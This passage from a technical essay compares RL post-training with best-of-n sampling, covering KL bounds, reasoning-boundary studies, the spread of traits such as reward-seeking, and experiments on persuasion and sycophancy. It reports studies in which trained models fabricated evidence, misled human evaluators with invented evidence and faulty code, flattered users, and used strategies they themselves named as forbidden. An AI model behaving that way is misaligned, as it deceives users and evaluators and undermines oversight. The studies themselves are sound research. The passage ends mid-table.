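With 300,000 comparisons, the logarithm is 13.3 nats at p = 1 and 8.7 nats at p = 0.01. Supporting the 30 nats that Chan mentioned would take about five trillion comparisons even at p = 1. This estimate is probably too pessimistic for real reward models, because the theory assumes that a comparison gives no information about the quality of responses outside it. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with actual policy training to future work.

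### A bound against best-of-K

A model with a small enough shortfall on the KL-regularised objective must score almost as well as best-of-K. To see this, let G be the model's shortfall from the tilt on that objective. The tilt does at least as well on the objective as best-of-K, whose KL divergence is at most ln K − (K − 1)/K. The trained model's mean score is therefore at least

(best-of-K's mean score) − λ · (ln K − (K − 1)/K) − G.

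In the two-output example from the start, best-of-22 succeeds 90% of the time. If λ = 0.05 and G = 0.01, a single sample from the trained model succeeds at least 78% of the time. The true rate will usually be higher, because the tilt almost never fails at this λ.

*Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) proves a bound of this kind for responses generated by a different model. Such responses are common in practice. A training system may generate a large batch and update the model many times before generating another, so most of the batch comes from an outdated version. The usual remedy weights each response by how much more likely it is under the current model than under the one that generated it. This weight is a product of per-token ratios, so small errors compound. A ratio of 1.01 at each of 1,000 tokens gives a weight of about 21,000.

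Their method avoids these weights by relying on the fact that all outputs have the same penalised score R at the optimum. For a group of responses to the same prompt, the training loss is

λ · ln(average of exp(R/λ)) − average of R.

This is zero when all the penalised scores in the group are equal, and positive otherwise. If the responses come from the current model and the group is very large, the loss equals G.

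The method should also help preserve diversity, because among equally correct responses it favours those whose probability has grown less relative to the reference. In the ordinary-gradient example, each sample of the rare answer would have 6.8 times the weight of a sample of the common one in the first average.

When the training responses come from another model, the bound requires good coverage, meaning that the trained model doesn't give outputs a vastly higher probability than the model that generated them. The bound also subtracts terms for the size of the loss, the KL penalty and the limited amount of data. Groups of roughly K responses are enough for the bound. It applies to the mean score, so it doesn't imply that the model reproduces best-of-K's distribution. It also covers the loss on unfiltered groups, whereas the training runs kept only groups with both right and wrong answers.

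Those runs regularly replaced the reference with the current model. Zhang and Zhang prove that T perfect rounds at λ produce the same result as one round at λ/T, so ten such rounds at λ = 1 end at the tilt for λ = 0.1. The average score on five mathematics benchmarks was 46.6 with these replacements and 33.0 without them.

The comparison doesn't show whether the intermediate steps made the same target easier to reach, because fixing the reference also weakened the target tilt. The method tolerated outdated data well, keeping its accuracy as updates per batch of responses rose from 8 to 128, while GRPO's accuracy declined.

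### Which traits spread

Two models can reach the same score in different ways, and a safety researcher may care more about the difference than about the score. As 1/λ rises along the tilt path, the average of any trait of the outputs, such as truthfulness or length, changes at a rate equal to the trait's covariance with the score among the current outputs. This rule has the same form as the Price equation in evolutionary biology.

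In Marks's original example, the covariance between truth and persuasiveness is 1/9, so raising 1/λ from 0 to 4.5 adds half a point of truth. This agrees with the earlier calculation.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests the Price equation on GRPO, first with a small policy that stores a separate probability for every action. The reward depended only on a hidden quality of the action, but a second trait correlated with that quality. This trait became more common when the correlation was positive and rarer when it was negative, and the equation closely matched both changes. A trait couldn't spread if none of the available actions had it.

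These results count against the third step of Dalrymple's argument, which says that RL breaks correlations that don't themselves raise the score. But the kind of policy used here can't separate the trait from the quality, because each action has a fixed amount of both. A network, however, can learn to produce one without the other, as Marks's submodules did.

*Physics of RL* considers reward-seeking, a trait that can spread through shared weights. A reward-seeking system habitually reasons about how to get reward and then acts on that reasoning. For each training environment, the paper's toy model tracks how often the system reasons this way and how well it performs with and without it.

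Both kinds of reasoning can eventually earn a perfect score. If they start with an equal chance of success, the tilt by itself doesn't change their relative frequency. In the toy model, however, whichever improves sooner gains probability, which gives it more practice. Reward-seeking can become dominant in a single environment by starting out more successful or improving much faster.

Training on more environments can make reward-seeking take over if lessons about seeking reward transfer between tasks at least as well as task-specific skills do, and if reward-seeking gives an average advantage. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied training has to be before it takes over, and this relationship is roughly a straight line on logarithmic axes. The model assumes that getting better at a task without reward-seeking doesn't help a reward-seeking system at the same task. *Physics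 of RL* describes this assumption as probably quite unrealistic and proposes experiments to measure the advantages and transfers in small language models.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues, presents a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition. It breaks the change in a trait's frequency during RL into separate, measurable training pressures. The team tested it on several training pipelines and models. They want to identify which pressures make misaligned traits more common, so that developers can address the cause directly.

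Best-of-n can't carry a trait from one prompt to another, because choosing the highest-scoring answer to one prompt doesn't change how the model answers the next. It can still select reward-seeking answers on any prompt where they score well.

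## What training reaches that sampling cannot afford

Given enough draws, best-of-n sampling can return anything the base model might write. A commenter in the 2022 discussion suggested that RL could find outputs with zero probability under the base model. Chan replied that a language model gives every token some probability, so enough sampling would turn up whatever RL finds. The exceptions are rounding errors and top-p sampling, a common setting that discards the least likely tokens at each step. Chan called this a pedantic point, because nobody will draw the 10¹³ or so outputs needed to match a shift of 30 nats, which RL regularly produces. At 1,000 outputs a second, that would take over 300 years for one prompt.

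### Why the cost grows exponentially

The number of draws needed grows at least exponentially with the KL divergence from the base model, under any rule for choosing among them. Block and Polyanskiy (2023) prove in *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling* that no rule for picking one of n draws, including best-of-n, can make an output more than n times as likely as it is under the base model. The KL divergence is the average log of this ratio, so it can't exceed ln n. Matching a distribution K nats away therefore takes at least eᴷ draws. Best-of-n takes about eᴷ⁺¹, which is 29 trillion for 30 nats.

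Suppose a problem has 20 parts, and the base model gets each part right half the time. It solves the whole problem about once in a million outputs. A trained model that gets each part right 99% of the time solves the whole problem 82% of the time. Its KL divergence from the base model is only 0.64 nats per part, but this adds up to 12.7 nats over the whole problem, and the number of samples the base model needs doubles with every part. If each part can be scored separately, the user can instead select the best draw after every part. With seven draws per part, or 140 short draws in total, this method solves the problem 85% of the time.

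Even an approximate match can take far more than eᴷ draws. Block and Polyanskiy measure the error by the total variation distance ε, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Apart from a small factor, exp(4K/ε) draws are always enough, and some targets need at least ½ · exp(K/(2ε)). Suppose the target returns a certain kind of text 20% of the time and otherwise behaves like the base model, which returns such text once in 40 million outputs. The KL divergence K is then about 3 nats, so eᴷ is only about 20. But to keep the error to at most 0.1, sampling must return this text at least 10% of the time, which takes about 4 million draws.

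The estimate eᴷ is better when the log-ratio is similar for most of the target's outputs. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove a result of this kind for importance sampling, which estimates an average under one distribution by reweighting draws from another. As *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) states their theorem, exp(K + t) draws give an average relative error of at most

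exp(−t/4) + 2 · √(probability that the log-ratio exceeds K + t/2).

With exp(K − t) draws and a large t, the estimate almost always falls short unless the log-ratio is often well below K. In filtering, the ideal case, all passing outputs have the same ratio, and the average number of draws is exactly eᴷ. For Gaussian scores, the log-ratios of the 30-nat tilt have a standard deviation of 7.7 nats, and getting within ε = 0.1 of this tilt takes at least 9 × 10¹⁶ draws, about 8,000 times e³⁰.

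Matching an RL model's score can take far fewer draws than matching its distribution. In the earlier example, the model is 20 nats from the base but scores no higher than best-of-100, so 100 draws are enough to match its score.

### Marks's estimate

Marks concluded that filtering can be uncompetitive because, in the three-submodule example, it takes roughly exp(μC²) samples to match the RL model's average persuasiveness of μC.

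The Gaussian tail gives a more accurate figure. With equal weights, μA = 1 and standard deviations of 1, the RL model's average lies z = (2μC − 1)/√2 standard deviations above the base model's. The expected number of draws is then about

z · √(2π) · exp((μC − ½)²).

| μC | Marks's estimate | Gaussian tail |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55 | 59 |
| 3 | 8,100 | 4,900 |
| 4 | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
| 5 | 72 billion | 10 billion |
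| 6 | 4.3 × 10¹⁵ | 2.7 × 10¹⁴ |

Marks's estimate is increasingly too high, but the number of draws needed still grows too fast for sampling to be practical. That number also depends heavily on how varied the base model is. If the submodules' standard deviations were 2 instead of 1, filtering at μC = 4 would take only about 150 draws.

### Repeated selection

Training can reach these distances because it can move in steps. Sessa and colleagues point out that applying best-of-n to a model that already produces best-of-n outputs gives best-of-n². If a developer repeatedly trains the latest model to imitate its own best-of-4 outputs perfectly, each round needs only four draws per training prompt. After five rounds, a single sample follows the original model's best-of-1,024 distribution. After 23 rounds, it follows best-of-70-trillion, which is 30.9 nats from the original model.

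Sessa and colleagues tested the idea on summarisation with n = 2 and n = 4, starting a new round every 1,000 training steps. Rewards levelled off in single-round runs with n = 4, 8 and 16 but kept rising in the repeated version, with about the same trade-off between score rank and KL divergence. In a later test, they trained a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model to imitate best-of-2 sampling from a slowly moving average of its past weights, instead of from a copy they replaced every 50 steps. The reward rose equally fast with clearly less KL divergence, so at least one of the two versions was not following the exact best-of-n path.

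Small errors in imitation compound over the rounds. Suppose each new model imitates best-of-4 in 90% of its outputs and otherwise behaves like the previous model. After five rounds, the very best outputs are 693 times as likely as under the base model, compared with 1,024 times with perfect imitation. About one output in 93,000 falls below the base model's median, which would practically never happen with best-of-1,024.

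Errors that favour a bad output are more dangerous. Suppose the base model writes a faulty, top-scoring text once in 10¹² outputs. Best-of-1,024 can raise an output's probability at most 1,024-fold, so it returns this text about once in a billion times. Repeated training can exceed that limit once a round makes an error. If the first round accidentally raises the text's probability to one in 1,000, four perfect rounds after that raise it to 23%.

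Even perfect repetition carries over the flaws of the score, so five rounds of best-of-4 over-optimise exactly as much as best-of-1,024, though for far less money. Repetition also needs a score that distinguishes between the outputs drawn. If only one output in a million passes a test, all four draws will almost always fail, leaving no passing output to imitate in the first round.

### Base models with many attempts

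If RL mostly raises the probability of outputs that the base model already produces occasionally, a moderate number of samples from the base model should match the RL-trained model. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this for RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a program marks each answer as right or wrong. It compared models before and after RL by pass@k, the success rate of best-of-k with a perfect checker.

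The mathematics experiments used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 8B, on six benchmarks ranging from GSM8K's school problems to the AIME 2024 competition. Other experiments tested models for programming and visual reasoning. The RL-trained models did better than the base models with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine percentage points with 128 attempts per problem. On AIME 2024, the problems that the RL-trained model could solve were almost a subset of those that the base model could solve.

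In one run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. Each of six RL algorithms left a gap of more than 40 points between the trained model's single-attempt accuracy and the base model's pass@256. Training on a stronger model's answers, by contrast, raised the whole pass@k curve above the base model's.

These results support the claim that best-of-n can reach what RL reaches, at least for these models and when a perfect checker picks the correct attempt.

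The exponential tilt can't explain the loss at large k. With a pass-or-fail score, it raises the success rate on every problem that the base model sometimes solves, so pass@k rises for every k. The loss must therefore come from the training process, the limits of the model, or poor transfer to new problems. Most of these runs had no KL penalty. When Yue and colleagues added one with a weight of 0.001, accuracy at one attempt was similar, but pass@128 was much lower than without it. At that weight, a divergence of 30 nats lowers the score by only 0.03 points, so the result is weak evidence about stronger penalties.

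### Lucky answers

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, object that pass@k counts correct answers reached by faulty reasoning. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses at any given problem would include the right answer 64% of the time.

Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with an RL-trained version and required both the answer and the reasoning to be correct. An 8-billion-parameter model judged the reasoning several times for each response. Under this test, the RL-trained model led on AIME 2024 and 2025 at every number of samples k up to 1,024. The 2025 problems are better evidence because they came out after the base model's training data ended. The two models differed little on two easier benchmarks, and the RL-trained model showed no improvement on Minerva.

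Lucky guesses are unlikely to explain all of Yue and colleagues' results. They read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest GSM8K questions that each model solved. The base model had at least one sound argument for 24 of 25 questions, and the RL-trained model for 23 of 25. They found the same crossover in programming, where a guess almost never passes all the tests. But their check of AIME 2024 covered only a handful of questions, so Wen and colleagues' objection remains serious for competition mathematics. If the objection is right, best-of-1,024 reaches the RL model's answers but not its reasoning, and a score based only on answers doesn't measure that difference.

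### Problems that become solvable

RL can also make some problems newly solvable even when total pass@k falls. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with eight attempts per problem and no KL penalty. They tracked the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable early in training, while a larger number of other problems stopped being solvable.

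They blame the losses on continued training on problems the model can already solve. One success in eight attempts suggests a success rate of about 12.5%, and at that rate at least one of 256 attempts will almost certainly succeed. Further updates can't raise pass@256 on such a problem, but they still concentrate probability on a few solutions. Between the 5th and the 20th pass through the training data, average accuracy on two benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

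When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder benchmarks. Their full method, Bayesian Boundary Gating (BBG), puts most weight on these problems. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 16 | k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, base model | 64.5 | 76.2 | 90.8 | 96.2 |
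| MATH-500, GRPO | 77.5 | 81.7 | 88.3 | 93.0 |
| MATH-500, BBG | 75.6 | 81.6 | 91.6 | 96.6 |
| AIME 2025, base model | 7.4 | 11.4 | 26.4 | 53.3 |
| AIME 2025, GRPO | 10.8 | 15.1 | 26.3 | 46.7 |
| AIME 2025, BBG | 9.9 | 15.1 | 32.0 | 63.3 |

One attempt by the GRPO model does about as well as two attempts by the base model on both benchmarks, which is far below 10¹³. At k = 256, BBG solves three more AIME 2025 problems than the base model, a lead that looks large only because the competition has just 30 problems. BBG roughly equals the base model on the other three benchmarks at the same k.

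A model can also fail a problem 256 times and still be able to solve it. A model with a success rate of 0.1% fails 256 times in a row 77% of the time. Chen and colleagues, like Yue and colleagues, sampled with top-p at 0.95, and this setting alone may have excluded a few solutions. Chen and colleagues' result shows that best-of-256 doesn't cover everything RL reaches, but best-of-10,000 might.

### Longer training and partial credit

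*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) proposes that coverage shrinks early in training and can grow later. Rare tokens receive only small updates, as in the ordinary-gradient example, so a rare but better choice barely changes until the common good choice has almost stopped growing. The rare choice then starts to replace the common one, but only if it earns a higher reward. Equally correct answers don't replace each other, so longer training alone wouldn't restore lost variety. In Chen and colleagues' run, longer training made coverage worse.

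*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest case of RL passing a limit of the base model. The paper introduces a family of programming puzzles with a new syntax, which no model could have seen in training. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model solved none of them in 128 attempts. Training with a pass-or-fail reward made no progress, because every attempt earned zero. Rewarding the share of tests passed helped at first, but progress levelled off after about 100 steps with almost no complete solutions.

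Sun and colleagues then used partial credit as a warm-up and switched to the pass-or-fail reward. For about 450 steps, the model still solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles. Then its success rate rose suddenly, and it eventually solved all of them. In their other tests, the skill carried over to harder variants and new combinations, but mostly not to problems that needed a qualitatively different approach.

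If the base model made 128 attempts at each of the 100 test puzzles, its average success rate was probably below one in 4,000. The trained model would then be more than 8 nats from the base model. At the standard settings, those 450 steps used about 350,000 attempts, or 470 per training puzzle. Best-of-470 on the base model would probably fail on most puzzles, because each attempt is independent, whereas training can apply what it learns from one puzzle to the next. Here best-of-n doesn't match RL at a similar number of attempts per puzzle, although it might with a few thousand or a few million.

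### New combinations of skills

RL can also combine skills the base model already has to produce outputs that sampling would need too many samples to find. The base model may be able to do every part of a task and still almost never complete the whole, as in the 20-part problem. Yuan, Chen and colleagues, in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, report that models learn new skills during RL by composing old ones. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. After RL, their models handled more numbers and used forms of expression absent from training, though some forms stayed unreliable.

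Other experiments found that how well RL teaches a model to combine skills depends on what the model has practised. In *OMEGA* (2025), RL on two mathematical skills separately brought strong gains on each, but these didn't reliably carry over to problems that needed both. In *Composition-RL* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model solved 40% of three-part problems after ordinary RL and 69% after RL on two-part problems. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports that RL extended two-part chains to chains of three to five parts, but only if the earlier fine-tuning had included some two-part examples. Without them, RL brought no improvement, even though the model had all the separate skills.

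These studies mostly measure average accuracy, so they don't show how many complete answers the base model would need to draw to match the trained one. But they suggest that if RL teaches a model to chain steps reliably, that number grows exponentially with the length of the chain.

### Where the dispute stands

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) still holds that ordinary RLVR can only exploit, preserve or lose what the base model's distribution already contains. Taken literally, this is hard to refute, since the base model gives almost every output some probability. The forum post *Some Interesting Papers on RLVR* takes a similar view, but a commenter pointed to AlphaZero, a game-playing program that started without any knowledge and became superhuman through RL. Random play could also produce any brilliant game, but nobody could find one by sampling random games and keeping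 the best. The post's author suggested that language models may operate in a different regime.

For plain pass-or-fail training of models with up to 32 billion parameters, the evidence favours Yue and colleagues' view that a few samples and a perfect checker can achieve most of the gain in accuracy. The strongest counterexamples come from training that gave partial credit, included examples of combined skills, or concentrated on problems the model still fails. Wen and colleagues note that the cost of RL has kept most of this research to small and medium-sized models, so it gives little indication of how far much longer runs on the largest models go beyond what a practical amount of sampling can reach.

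## Experiments on persuasion and truth

In the reasoning experiments, programs could check the answers. But when people or reward models judge outputs by how convincing they are, they can rate a false output above a true one. In Marks's three-submodule model, selecting for persuasiveness raised truth only because Marks assumed a positive correlation between the two. Several experiments have since measured how optimising real language models for persuasion or approval affects truth.

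### Selecting the most persuasive reply

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports the largest of these experiments, which involved 76,977 UK adults and 19 language models. In each conversation, a model argued for a given stance on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The persuasive effect is the difference between their final ratings and those of a control group that had no such conversation. A version of GPT-4o with web search then rated the accuracy of 466,769 factual claims from the conversations. On a sample of messages, its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

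One condition, which Hackenburg and colleagues call reward modelling, is best-of-n sampling. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change the participant's mind. At each turn, the model talking to the participant wrote 12 candidate replies in the second study and 20 in the third, and the participant saw only the one with the highest predicted effect.

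The table shows the results for two Llama 3.1 models in the second study. Without any such help, these models had a persuasive effect of 7.3 points. In the second row, the models learned to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations, so this row isn't RL either.

| | Persuasive effect (points) | Share of accurate claims (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-12 at each turn | +2.32 | −2.22 |
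| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations | +0.26 (not significant) | +4.89 |

Best-of-12 made the models about a third more persuasive and slightly less accurate. Selection can lower accuracy only if the higher-scoring replies were already less accurate on average, apart from its effects on later turns. So for these models and issues, the score correlated negatively with accuracy, the opposite of what Marks assumed.

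The link between score and accuracy was also weak. If the score is Gaussian and accuracy falls linearly as it rises, the share of accurate claims drops by about 1.4 percentage points for each standard deviation. Under these assumptions, the exponential tilt that ideal KL-regularised RL produces would lower accuracy by 2.4 points, slightly more than the 2.2 points for best-of-12 at the same KL divergence of 1.57 nats per reply.

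Selecting from 12 replies at every turn has a much stronger effect than doing it once, because the effect compounds. Conversations lasted seven turns on average. Over seven replies, the KL divergence adds up to about 11 nats, and a particular sequence of replies can become up to 12⁷, or about 36 million, times as likely as without selection.

The gain was smaller for commercial models such as GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, at 0.63 points on top of 9.8. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models give more consistent replies, so the selector has less variation to choose from. The difference between two versions of GPT-4o was much larger. The March 2025 version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. OpenAI's training methods aren't public, so this difference can't be attributed to RL specifically.

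Conversations in the more persuasive conditions also tended to contain more factual claims. Best-of-12 added 1.15 claims per conversation. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence, rather than simply to be persuasive, raised its persuasive effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points. With the facts-and-evidence prompt, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, and 62% of them were accurate. With other prompts, it made fewer than 10, and 78% were accurate.

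The most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and selection produced a larger number of accurate claims than average, even though a smaller share of their claims was accurate. In these combinations, the models made 22.5 claims per conversation, of which 30% were inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16% over all conditions. Participants therefore received roughly 16 accurate and 7 inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about 5 and 1 in an average conversation.

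### Selecting arguments for a debate

Selection for persuasiveness can also help a judge find the truth. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used questions about science-fiction stories from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension test. The judge chose between two answers without seeing the story. In a debate, two models that could read the story argued for opposite answers. In a consultancy, a single model argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time.

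To make the arguments more persuasive, Khan and colleagues generated several drafts, and a language model without access to the story picked the most convincing one. The table gives the judges' accuracy when GPT-4 Turbo wrote the arguments with best-of-16.

| | Language-model judges | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

With language models as judges, stronger selection raised accuracy in debates and lowered it in consultancies. A consultancy judge's accuracy is

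½ + ½ · (success rate of correct consultants − success rate of incorrect consultants),

where success means convincing the judge. An accuracy of 54% means that correct consultants succeeded only 8 percentage points more often than incorrect ones. Selection narrowed this gap. Khan and colleagues suggest that their models, which had been through RLHF, were initially poor at defending wrong answers, so selection had more room to improve those arguments, including by deceptive means.

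In a debate, both sides benefit from selection, so the outcome depends on which side gains more. Khan and colleagues found that the side with the correct answer did. They measured this with Elo ratings, the system used in chess, in which a 200-point lead corresponds to winning 76% of the time. The more persuasive the debaters were, the larger the advantage of arguing for the correct answer.

A tool for quoting the story is part of the explanation. A program marked each quotation as verified if it matched the text exactly, and judges were told to trust only verified quotations. Without quotations, judges were less accurate in both debates and consultancies. They were most accurate when the models could only quote and couldn't argue. Khan and colleagues concede that without such a tool, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story.

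But verified quotations can't fully explain the result, because consultants had them too and selection still made consultancies less accurate. The opponent must also matter, since it can quote passages that the other side left out.

This experiment measures how accurate the judge is, not whether the model's own answers are true, because the researchers assigned the answers. A chatbot chooses its own answer, but it is otherwise more like a consultant than a debater because nobody argues the other side.

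### RL for persuasion in a simulated courtroom

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained language models to persuade a juror, played by another language model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. The cases came from trials at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. The model being trained played the prosecutor and had a fixed list of evidence that the juror couldn't see. Over three rounds, the prosecutor presented arguments, and after each one the juror stated a probability of conviction.

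The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters for 100 steps on 1,121 cases, and kept 100 cases for testing. The reward was the total rise in the juror's probability, plus a small bonus for using the correct format. The reward did not depend on honesty, although the researchers instructed the prosecutor in the prompt to be honest about the evidence.

With a "stubborn" juror, who started at a 0.1 probability of conviction, the smaller model raised the probability by an average of 0.49 before training and 0.86 afterwards. The larger model raised it by 0.37 before training and 0.86 afterwards. The highest possible rise was 0.9, so after training both models persuaded the juror almost completely.

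Fabricated claims, meaning evidence that wasn't on the list, rose from about one per game to more than six. After training, the smaller model fabricated evidence in nearly every game against a stubborn juror and in 73% of games against a neutral one who started at 50%. It also became more likely to misrepresent real evidence and to tell the juror directly what to believe. Fabrication also increased in two tasks outside the training, selling a house and giving nutrition advice.

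The penalty for drifting from the starting model had a weight of 0.01. If the penalty covers a whole game, a drift of 10 nats lowers the reward by only 0.1 points, while fully persuading a stubborn juror raises it by 0.9. The results therefore come from RL with a weak penalty and don't show what a strong one would do.

Wei and colleagues didn't try best-of-n on this task. If fabricated evidence persuades the juror, best-of-n would favour it too, but might need many samples to reach the same level of fabrication. Suppose the number of fabrications per game in the untrained model follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent events, with an average of one. Best-of-n would then need about 2,500 complete games per case to reach an average of six, even if it selected only for fabrications. Fewer games would be enough if some contain far more fabrications than a Poisson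 distribution predicts.

To test whether the models could recognise their own fabrications, the researchers asked them whether each invented claim was true. Claims from later in training were easier to recognise as false, but the models became worse at recognising any given set of claims as training went on. They also made more mistakes when asked in the middle of the trial than when asked the question on its own. Wei and colleagues conclude that some fabrications are failures to notice that a claim has no support, rather than deliberate deception.

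Counting false claims also misses some ways of misleading people. A prosecutor who mentions only the damaging evidence could say nothing false and still leave a juror with a false belief. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, treat persuasion as a choice of which information to reveal. They note that revealing only part of it often persuades better than revealing everything or nothing, and requires no deception. They used RL to make a Llama model with 3 billion parameters considerably more persuasive.

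### Attempts to reduce fabrication

Wei and colleagues first tried to change what the model knew before RL training. They gave it a list of 31 acceptable and 11 unacceptable strategies, and in some versions they also fine-tuned it on 614 games that used only acceptable ones. Both approaches initially reduced the number of unacceptable strategies by 6% to 45%, but RL that rewarded only the juror's belief soon brought them back. In some games, the model correctly stated in its written reasoning which strategies were forbidden, then used them in its argument.

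Changing the reward worked better. A language model checked each game and subtracted 0.3 points for every unacceptable strategy it found, so three such strategies would cancel out the largest possible gain. The table shows the changes after 200 training steps, against a stubborn juror.

| Starting point | Model size (parameters) | Unacceptable strategies | Rise in juror's belief |
|---|---|---|---|
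| List of strategies only | 4 billion | −56.7% | +27.3% |
| List of strategies only | 8 billion | −55.3% | +26.0% |
| List and GPT-5.4-mini's examples | 4 billion | −72.1% | +31.0% |
| List and GPT-5.4-mini's examples | 8 billion | −60.5% | +48.5% |

Without the penalty, the juror's shift in belief grew by 76% for the smaller model and 132% for the larger one. The penalty made these gains much smaller but did not eliminate them. It reduced coercive strategies more than it reduced false or distorted claims.

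The researchers also trained the models to detect fabricated evidence. Detection became almost perfect, but the models used about as many unacceptable strategies as before. Failure to notice fabrications therefore can't be the main reason for the behaviour. A model that can recognise false claims still has no incentive to avoid them.

A user of best-of-n could subtract the same penalty from each candidate's score before selecting. Either way, the penalty relies on a checker that can identify false claims. Identifying them is fairly easy with a fixed list of evidence and much harder in an open conversation. In this experiment, the language model that played the juror also served as the checker, so some claims that fooled the juror may also have fooled the checker.

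### Human evaluators after RLHF

In an earlier study, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of RL on human judges. They trained models with PPO to answer QuALITY questions and to write programs. For the questions, they used two reward models, one trained on general human preferences and the other on judgements of answers to this kind of question. For the programs, the reward depended on passing the two simplest tests. Human evaluators then had three minutes to judge an answer or ten to judge a program.

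| | Questions, general reward | Questions, specific reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human approval (percentage points) | +9.4 | +6.0 | +14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate, before | 40.8% | 42.9% | 31.3% |
| Evaluators' error rate, after | 48.2% | 58.5% | 45.7% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. On questions that the models got wrong both before and after training with the specific reward, evaluators accepted 41% of the answers before training and 65% afterwards. The trained models defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and wrote faulty programs that passed the evaluators' own tests.

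In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the original paper's code and found that the setup gave the models little chance to learn the truth. The reward models received the question and the argument but not the story. The model being trained received only about the first 480 of the story's roughly 5,000 tokens. GPT-4o estimated that 86–88% of the shortened stories didn't contain enough information to answer the question. When Chandna, Fluri and Carroll ran the original code themselves, the trained model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

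They then repeated the training with the general reward model, written reasoning, a newer Llama model, and the full story for both models. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the other changes but shortened the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement came from access to the full story.

Jiaxin Wen, first author of the original study, told Chandna and colleagues that the reward model didn't see the story because the judges in Khan and colleagues' debates hadn't seen all of it either. Those judges, however, saw verified quotations and an opponent's arguments. A reward model given only one argument and no story can score the argument on little except how convincing it sounds.

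Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human evaluations or the training with the specific reward, and they only partly examined the programming task. They accept that optimising for approval can create incentives to mislead people. But the same kind of training made the model more accurate when the score contained information about the truth. This suggests that, for these questions, the outcome depended less on RL itself than on whether the score contained that information.

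### Sycophancy under both methods

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a user even when the user is wrong. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, examined it under both best-of-n and RL, using the reward model from Claude 2's training. They measured several forms of it, including how much a model's accuracy changed when the user suggested an answer and how often the model repeated a user's mistake about who had written a poem.

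As optimisation became stronger, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. Best-of-n reduced the two forms described above in the model that Sharma and colleagues sampled from. But its answers were less truthful than those of best-of-n with a modified score. They made the modified score by showing the same reward model a conversation in which the user explicitly asked for truthful answers.

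Sharma and colleagues' analysis of human preferences helps explain these mixed results. They had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of responses in terms of 23 features, then measured how well each feature predicted people's choices. Agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors, but people also preferred truthful responses, other things being equal. In a separate test, people and reward models usually preferred a response that corrected the user, but sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic one instead. A higher score can therefore go with more truth on some prompts and less on others.

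Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived the exact condition for each method. Let g be 1 if an output agrees with the user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. The changes in the rate of sycophancy are

- exponential tilt: Cov(g, exp(r/λ)) / Z
- best-of-n: n · Cov(g, Fⁿ⁻¹)

where both covariances are over the base model's outputs to the same prompt. Each method increases sycophancy if sycophantic outputs have a higher average weight than the others. For a very weak tilt, this simply means a higher average score. The change is also proportional to the base model's rate of sycophancy multiplied by its rate of other outputs, so there is little to amplify if the model almost never agrees with false beliefs.

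The answer can differ between the two conditions. Suppose half of the base model's outputs correct the user and score 1. The other half are sycophantic. Of these, 95% score 0 and 5% are so flattering that they score 5.

| Method | KL from base (nats) | Sycophantic outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0 | 50% |
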